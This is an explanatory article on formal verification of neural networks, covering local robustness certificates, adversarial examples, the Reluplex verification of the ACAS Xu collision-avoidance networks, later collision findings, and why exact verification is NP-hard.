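# Certified Local Robustness in Neural Network Verification

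## What it means to verify a trained network

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers. It grew out of formal verification, which proves that software and hardware do what their designers intended, and it drew wide attention in 2017, when researchers used a program named Reluplex to prove properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Most work since then concerns local robustness, largely because it is a requirement that people can write down. A network is locally robust if its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared the field's tools on 79 networks, and all the tools had to prove local robustness.

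### A network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple activation function to every number in the result. Most of the networks that verifiers can handle use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer of a classifier returns one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of examples.

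Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compare two tiny networks, each of which takes two numbers, passes them through three ReLUs and returns one number. In the first, the ReLUs compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output is the sum of the first two values minus the third. A reader can work out by hand that this is the larger of the two inputs, because the last two terms combine to give x₂ and the first adds any excess of x₁ over x₂. The second network has the same shape but uses weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Bollig gives its output for three inputs (3.049 for the pair 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, 92.79 for 4 and 93) and remarks that it is less clear what this network computes.

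### Tests, proofs and certificates

The opaque network does not always return approximately the larger input, although those three outputs suggest that it does. Its output can never fall below 0.07, because the three weights that lead into the output are all positive, a ReLU never returns less than zero, and the output layer adds a constant of 0.07. For the pair −5 and −4, the network returns exactly 0.07, while the larger input is −4. This bound holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, and it refutes a guess that all three tests had supported.

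Verification aims at arguments of this kind for networks far too large for a pencil. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the methods, describe the usual way to validate a network as running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs, which can never exhaust an input space that is infinite for practical purposes. The alternative starts from a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Liu and colleagues write it as a set of inputs X, a set of outputs Y, and the claim

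x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network. In the example above, X contains all pairs of numbers and Y contains all numbers from 0.07 upwards.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. It can report that the property holds, that it fails (usually with a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or that the result is unknown. A report that the property holds is a certificate, and X is then the certified region. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reports "unknown" is sound. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, and many of them give up completeness for speed.

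The network that computes a maximum shows how this happens. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true output never exceeds 1. A fast verifier might bound each ReLU separately. It would find that max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most 1, max(0, x₂) is at most 1, and max(0, −x₂) is zero, so the output is at most 2. That bound is correct but loose, because the first two values cannot both reach 1 for the same input. The verifier can certify that the output stays below 3, but it has to report "unknown" when asked whether the output stays at or below 1, although the answer is yes. A relaxation replaces a network's exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it, as the separate bounds do here. A complete verifier has to recover the precision that the relaxation lost. For ReLU networks this exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

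### Why program verification did not carry over

Verification requires someone to specify X and Y, which is often the easy part for ordinary software. A programmer can state the purpose of a sorting routine in one line: for every list, return the same items in order. A verifier then checks the routine against that statement. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) note in *When to Trust AI* that engineers already use such tools on distributed computation, security protocols and hardware.

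A network that recognizes cats has no statement of purpose in this sense. Its developers collected photographs, people labelled them, and training fitted the weights to the labels. The labels give the right answer for a large but finite number of images and leave it unspecified for all others. As Bollig points out, networks follow a precise sequence of instructions, so formal methods apply to them in principle, but there is no definition of a correct answer. Writing down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat is extremely hard, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary.

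Some requirements for networks are easier to state. Bollig mentions fairness, for instance that a network that assigns credit should ignore sensitive features of the applicant, and requirements on controllers, for instance that a variable that reaches a critical threshold should soon fall back below it. These requirements can be stated because each number involved, such as an applicant's age or a temperature, has a meaning on its own, unlike the brightness of a single pixel.

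### The hope of proofs about an AI's own code

Writers on the risks of advanced AI had earlier hoped for much more than facts about individual images. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, started from the result in the theory of computation that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design one bridge that carries a 30-ton vehicle without predicting which of all possible structures would. Yudkowsky also proposed the formal proofs used for chips, in which people guide the search and a machine checks every step, as a model for an AI that rewrites its own code and has to keep its goals intact through a long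 series of changes.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, were more exact about what such a proof could show. They conceded that nobody could prove how an agent's plans would turn out in the world, but thought strong guarantees about its motivations might be possible because code runs on almost perfectly deterministic hardware. Their example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its program could not show that it would win, but might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

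This hope depended on code that somebody had designed. The designed part of a trained network is a short program for multiplying matrices, which people understand completely and which is much the same whether the network sorts photographs or plays chess. Everything particular to the network's behaviour is in its weights, which contain no line stating a goal that an inspector could find. Yudkowsky had some sense of this in 2006, when he likened the early faith in layered networks to alchemy. *Provably safe systems* (2023) instead proposes that an AI system may remain inscrutable but must supply a machine-checkable proof that each action it recommends is safe. Someone must then formally model the surroundings of that action, and the paper's claim that even social systems can be modelled precisely is a lot to accept on trust.

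### From small proofs to adversarial examples

Proofs about networks themselves began with small networks of a few dozen hidden units at most. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella showed how to prove that the output of such a network stays within fixed bounds. Their method replaced each smooth activation function with a coarse set of intervals that contained it, and refined the intervals whenever this approximation produced a counterexample that the real network did not share. Such bounds are useful for a network that outputs a physical quantity, but much less useful for one that classifies images.

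One property to verify in image classifiers came from an experiment unrelated to proof. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they ran a numerical optimizer on a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the wrong label. This worked for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)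 still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted change to a real input, made so that the model gives a wrong output.

Measurements on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show why ordinary testing had missed the problem. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on the same images. A tester who tried thousands of noisy copies would have concluded that the network was stable, because the bad inputs are rare and only a directed search finds them.

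Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data and scaled the adversarial changes made for one of them to size 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interprets such results as suggesting that classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. It adds that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

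### The local robustness formula

Szegedy and colleagues had treated it as obvious that a tiny change cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. That assumption is enough for a specification, and it requires no definition of a cat. Whatever the image x₀ shows, images that barely differ from x₀ show it too, so the network ought to give them the same label. Liu and colleagues and Kwiatkowska and Zhang state the property in nearly the same form:

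for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε: fₖ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every label j ≠ k

Here k is the correct label of x₀, fₖ is the network's score for that label, and the radius ε is the largest change allowed. The input set X is the ball of radius ε around x₀, and the output set Y contains every list of scores in which label k has the highest score. With ten labels, this gives nine inequalities between scores, and any x′ in the ball that violates one of them is an adversarial example. The only human judgement in the formula is the label of the image x₀. Some versions instead set k to the label the network predicts for x₀, so a network that classifies a cat as a dog can still satisfy the formula.

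The double bars denote distance, and the subscript p specifies which kind. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel of one of the 784-pixel digits by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 from the original and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. Turning one black pixel of the original white instead gives a distance of 1 by either measure. Of these two images, an L∞ certificate with radius 0.1 covers only the brightened one, and an L2 certificate with radius 1 covers only the one with the white pixel.

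The choice of distance therefore decides which changes a proof covers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. An L∞ certificate with a small radius does not cover such a large change to one pixel. Liu and colleagues write that the L∞ distance is so common partly because an L∞ ball is a box, which linear inequalities describe exactly.

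Even a small ball contains far too many images to test them all. If the digits have 256 levels of grey, a radius of 0.1 allows up to 51 values for each pixel, and so up to 51⁷⁸⁴ different images around one original, a number with 1,339 digits. Verifiers treat pixels as real numbers, so they cover infinitely many images.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest ε for which the answer stays the same. An adversarial example shows that this radius is smaller than the distance at which the example was found, and a certificate shows that it is at least as large as the certified ε. These two bounds can be far apart. Szegedy and colleagues gave a crude way to get a lower bound. They bounded how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiplied the bounds together, noting that a small product would rule out adversarial examples. Their bounds for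 the eight main layers of AlexNet range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 790,000, before counting its normalization layers. Even if the top score exceeded the runner-up by 10, a product that large would guarantee the same answer only for changes with an L2 size of up to about 0.00001.

A certificate covers only the inputs around one test image, so to evaluate a whole network, researchers run the verifier on many test images. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate at a stated radius. Each certificate is a proof about infinitely many inputs, but certified accuracy is a statistic from a finite sample. Researchers can use it to estimate certified accuracy on similar new images, but a new image has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

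## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks: ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The networks that Reluplex verified in 2017 have five inputs, each a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed, whereas an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Experts could therefore specify how these networks should behave without referring to particular examples, which is unusual for trained networks.

### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

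Every large commercial aircraft carries a system that warns its pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Engineers later began developing a newer system, ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu gives the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

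The designers computed the best advisory for each combination of sensor readings in advance, using a mathematical model of encounters that balances the probability of a collision against the harm of unnecessary alerts. They stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

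Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 in all. Its five inputs are the distance ρ between the two aircraft in feet, the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (discretized to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds) determine which of the 45 networks runs.

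Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the tested points.

### Requirements in feet and radians

Katz and his co-authors wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

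The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. Whatever else the system does in this situation, it should not report that no turn is necessary. Property 1 covers the reverse case, an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500

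The certified regions differ from the small balls around test images in the previous section. Property 1 places no limit on either angle, so a proof covers a slow, distant intruder in any direction and on any heading.

Experts can still get a specification wrong, and the search for counterexamples revealed such a mistake in property 2. This property uses the same inputs as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five advisories. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which the property applied. Katz and colleagues then judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away.

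### Verification as a satisfiability question

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, and SMT solvers build on SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas whose basic statements come from some branch of mathematics, such as equations and inequalities over real numbers, as in "(x ≥ 3 or y ≤ 2) and x + y = 4". Inside the SMT solver, a SAT solver chooses which side of each "or" to try, and a theory solver checks whether the chosen statements can all hold at once. If they cannot, the SAT solver makes another choice.

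To verify a property, the user has the solver search for a violation. For property 3, the formula consists of the five conditions on the inputs, equations that describe the network, and four inequalities that require the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than each of the other four scores. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

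The weights of a network give linear equations, which solvers handle well, but the ReLUs are harder. If a ReLU has input b and output f, then either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. A general SMT solver treats this as an "or" and may have to try every combination of choices. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How Reluplex repairs before it splits

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method gives every variable a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value, which starts at zero. It also adds to each equation an extra variable that must equal zero, so any error in an equation appears as a variable outside its bounds. The algorithm repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable, moves it back within its bounds, and adjusts the variables that depend on it, which may push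 another variable out of bounds. It stops with a solution once every variable is within its bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables that determine it can move in a direction that would help, the system has no solution.

Katz and his co-authors extended this tolerance of temporary errors to ReLUs. Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b and f, and allows them to violate f = max(0, b) temporarily. It first corrects the variables that are out of bounds, then looks for a pair that violates this equation. It repairs the pair by changing either b or f. If the repair pushes any variables out of bounds, it corrects those before continuing.

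The worked example in the Reluplex paper is a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The ReLUs receive b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and output f₁ and f₂, and the network's output is y = f₁ + f₂. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
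| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The input 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without ever deciding in advance whether either ReLU was active.

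Repairs alone do not always work. Suppose that x can be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the question is whether y can reach 1.5. f₁ and f₂ can each be as large as 1, so their separate bounds do not rule out a sum of 1.5. But the first ReLU needs a positive x and the second a negative one, so each repair breaks another constraint. Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. If b₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0 and the second ReLU outputs zero. If b₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero. In both cases y is at most 1, so there is no solution.

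In the example, fixing the sign of b₁ also fixed the sign of b₂, so one split settled two ReLUs. Reluplex continually computes tighter bounds from the equations to find such consequences. In the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds determined all the others. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of the earlier splits caused the contradiction and undoes all the later ones together.

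Katz and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound and complete, and that the exact problem is NP-complete. Their program, however, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and recomputes its equations if the error is too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### The results of 2017

Katz et al. first compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three almost immediately and timed out on the five that required case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measured how quickly the tools find an input, not how quickly they prove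 that none exists.

The ten properties required proofs, and these took much longer.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2 | Same inputs: "clear of conflict" does not score worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
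| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
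| 9 | Intruder near after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a second network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 network-property combinations, found counterexamples for 36 and failed to finish five. The finished checks took about ten days of computing. Property 7 was probably the hardest because its region is nearly the whole input range of its network. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

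### Robustness checks on the same networks

The paper also includes some early local robustness proofs. Katz and his co-authors took one of the 45 networks and five arbitrary inputs, and checked whether the advisory stays the same for all points within an L∞ distance δ of each input, for five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases and found adversarial examples in the other six. The fourth input was robust at δ = 0.025 but not at 0.05, so its maximal safe radius lies between those values.

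Larger regions take longer to verify because more ReLUs become unstable. For the fifth input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and just over four hours at 0.1.

These checks required much less knowledge of aviation than the ten properties, since the user supplies only an input and a number, but they also establish less. The same δ applies to a distance and to an angle, so it does not describe any recognizable situation in the air. They also compare the network's advisory only with its own advisory at the chosen input, which may be wrong. Finding the correct advisory for an arbitrary encounter requires consulting the lookup table.

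Katz and his co-authors also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Marabou and the later benchmark

In 2019 Guy Katz and others presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as a framework for verifying and analysing neural networks. They also extended the first four properties to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems when added to the six properties that each apply to a single network. The ACAS Xu problems became a standard test for verifiers.

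These problems have since become easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem, whereas the original times ranged from seconds to days. Three tools settled all 186 within that limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. They ran on graphics processors, so better hardware accounts for some of the gain. Even a deliberately simple entry, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without any case splits, settled 92. Marabou did not compete, although its developers contributed another of the competition's benchmarks.

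### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

All the properties so far concern a single output: for each input in a region, the network's scores must satisfy some condition. The purpose of the system is to keep aircraft apart, which depends on a long series of outputs. Each advisory turns the ownship, the turn changes the distance and angles, and these are the next inputs to the network. A closed-loop property is a requirement on this whole process. If s is the state of the two aircraft, f(s) the advisory, and g a function that gives the state one second later, then the process is

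sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ))

and safety means that no sequence that begins in a permitted starting state ever reaches a collision.

Property 3 shows how much the two kinds of requirement can differ. It covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than one second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Requiring a turn is still reasonable, and all 42 proofs are valid, but the proofs don't show whether the system would have avoided the situation by acting earlier. Katz and colleagues recognized this limitation and suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that the advisories prevent collisions.

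Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such an analysis for the whole range of speeds and starting positions. Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system, and a collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

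They rounded the state of the aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network. This left finitely many inputs, so they could run the network on them instead of reasoning about its ReLUs. To avoid trying all starting positions, they worked backwards from the possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each advisory. They ran the networks on the rounded states there, kept only those in which the system would have issued that advisory, and repeated the step. If no states remain, the rounded system is safe. If the steps lead back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a collision, and they replayed that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If this avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again.

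### Collisions in the original system

The search usually found an encounter in less than a minute in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one, a fast intruder approaches an ownship flying at 140 feet per second. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps turning the ownship, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. The system's range is too short for such a slow aircraft, or its first turns are too weak.

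In another, less excusable encounter, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114 and has already left the intruder's path. If both had flown straight from Bak and Tran's starting state, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. Instead, at a distance of about 54,500 feet, the system advises a weak right turn, then further turns for almost a minute. These turns take the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 feet.

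None of the ten properties applies at any moment of that encounter, so the collision would still happen even if all ten held for every network. The ownship is too slow for properties 1 to 4, the two aircraft never have the nearly opposite headings that properties 5 and 6 require, and the other four concern networks that the system never uses when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

A third case involves a slow intruder, at 390 feet per second, and takes 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the angle θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. The physical situation barely changes, but the two inputs lie at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. A local robustness certificate with a small radius could not detect the problem,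 because a small ball around one of these inputs does not contain the other.

Bak and Tran also tested how easily random simulation finds such cases. They ran 150 million encounters at equal altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. They chose the starting states uniformly, so this rate does not estimate the risk in real traffic. The simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any simulated collision, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

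Developers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces near collisions over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter with the intruder from behind. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results do not show whether the networks introduced this behaviour or copied it from the lookup table.

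### The conditions under which a safety proof succeeded

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, they proved the system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the proof does not cover most unmanned aircraft. They also proved the system safe, in about a minute, with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

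Lowering the range slightly, to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, made the proof fail, and a finer grid then produced a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. This collision is less certain than the others because the aircraft start at different altitudes, so the system switches between networks as τ falls, and the two papers disagree about one of the nine values of τ (40 seconds in the 2017 paper, 50 in the later one). The final distance, 498.5 feet, is also only just below the limit.

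The safety proofs apply to the system with rounding and do not carry over to the original networks, because the method never checks their advisories between grid points. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could be an advantage for certification if it is built into the deployed system. A system that rounds its inputs in flight behaves like a large lookup table, and the proof then applies to the system on board, under the same assumptions about sensors and intruders.

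## A logic puzzle written as a network: why exact verification is NP-hard

Reluplex took about two days to complete one of the ACAS Xu proofs. The problem is NP-complete, which suggests that the long running time was not just a weakness of the program. Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by translating a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network, so that any program that verifies the network also solves the puzzle.

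### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

The puzzle is called 3-SAT. It has variables, each true or false, and clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here is a formula with three variables and two clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

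Making A true and the other two false solves the puzzle, because A satisfies the first clause and "not B" satisfies the second. Three variables have eight possible assignments, so a reader can try them all, but a hundred variables have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may be much harder than checking it. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such evidence.

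A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this. To show that another problem is NP-hard, it is enough to translate 3-SAT into it in polynomial time.

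### From clauses to ReLUs

The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes SAT ReLU, a benchmark built with this translation. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created it to test verifiers for bugs, which requires problems with known answers. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and 1 to 5 clauses per variable. He then turned each formula into a network with a single hidden layer.

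The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has one ReLU per clause, two ReLUs per variable, and two outputs. The following formulas fit that description. Let s be the number of true literals in a clause, where a variable x contributes x and its negation contributes 1 − x. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The first output combines all the clauses:

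y₁ = 1 − (sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then y₁ is 1 when every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise.

Nothing so far prevents an input of 0.5, which corresponds to no assignment. The second output detects such inputs:

y₂ = sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables

For x up to 0.5 the ReLU outputs zero and the term equals x. Above 0.5 it equals 1 − x. The term is therefore zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, and otherwise positive. (The other ReLU for each variable just carries x through the hidden layer.)

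For the two-clause formula, with inputs a, b and c, the first output is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

A counterexample in this benchmark is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

| a, b, c | s in clause 1 | s in clause 2 | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | no, clause 1 is false |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no, clause 2 is false |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
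| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no, a and b are neither 0 nor 1 |

The third row is the solution found above. The fourth would pass for a solution if the network had only its first output.

### Proving that a puzzle has no solution

A verifier has to determine whether every input in the cube satisfies y₁ < 1 or y₂ > 0. Finding a counterexample solves the puzzle, and certifying the property proves that the puzzle has no solution.

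Three variables allow eight different clauses that use each variable once, negated or not. Each clause excludes exactly one assignment. For example, (A or B or C) excludes the one in which all three are false. A formula with all eight clauses therefore has no solution, and its network is safe. At each corner of the cube exactly one clause is false, so y₁ is 0. In the middle of the cube, however, every variable is 0.5, so every clause has s = 1.5 and y₁ is 1. Only the second output, which is 1.5 there, rules this point out, so a verifier must consider both outputs to prove the property.

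Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, because one such input is enough to prove a "yes". Deciding whether the property holds is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete, and a counterexample proves a "no". If NP and coNP differ, as most specialists expect, some true properties of networks have no short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

The competition's rules reflect this asymmetry. When two tools disagree, the organizers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because they can check its counterexample by running the network once. No such check exists yet for a claim that a property holds. Ladner and his co-authors describe having the tools produce proofs of these claims as a longer-term goal.

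### Two gaps in the 2017 proof

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that Katz and colleagues' theorem was true but neither half of its proof was correct.

The first half of the proof had to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed an input as the evidence, which a computer can check by running the network. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not show that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are not. With this list, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can check in polynomial time whether they have a solution. The expanded version of their work, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing bound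 on the number of digits.

The other half had to translate 3-SAT into a network, and the mistake was in the part meant to force inputs to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small constant ε. For every x between 0 and 1, its value lies between 0 and ε, but they claimed this held only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs output zero, so the input is accepted. The middle of the cube would then count as a solution to the formula with eight clauses, which has none. Sälzer and Lange replaced this part with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the translation slightly differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap in the first half.

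### Hardness in small networks and small regions

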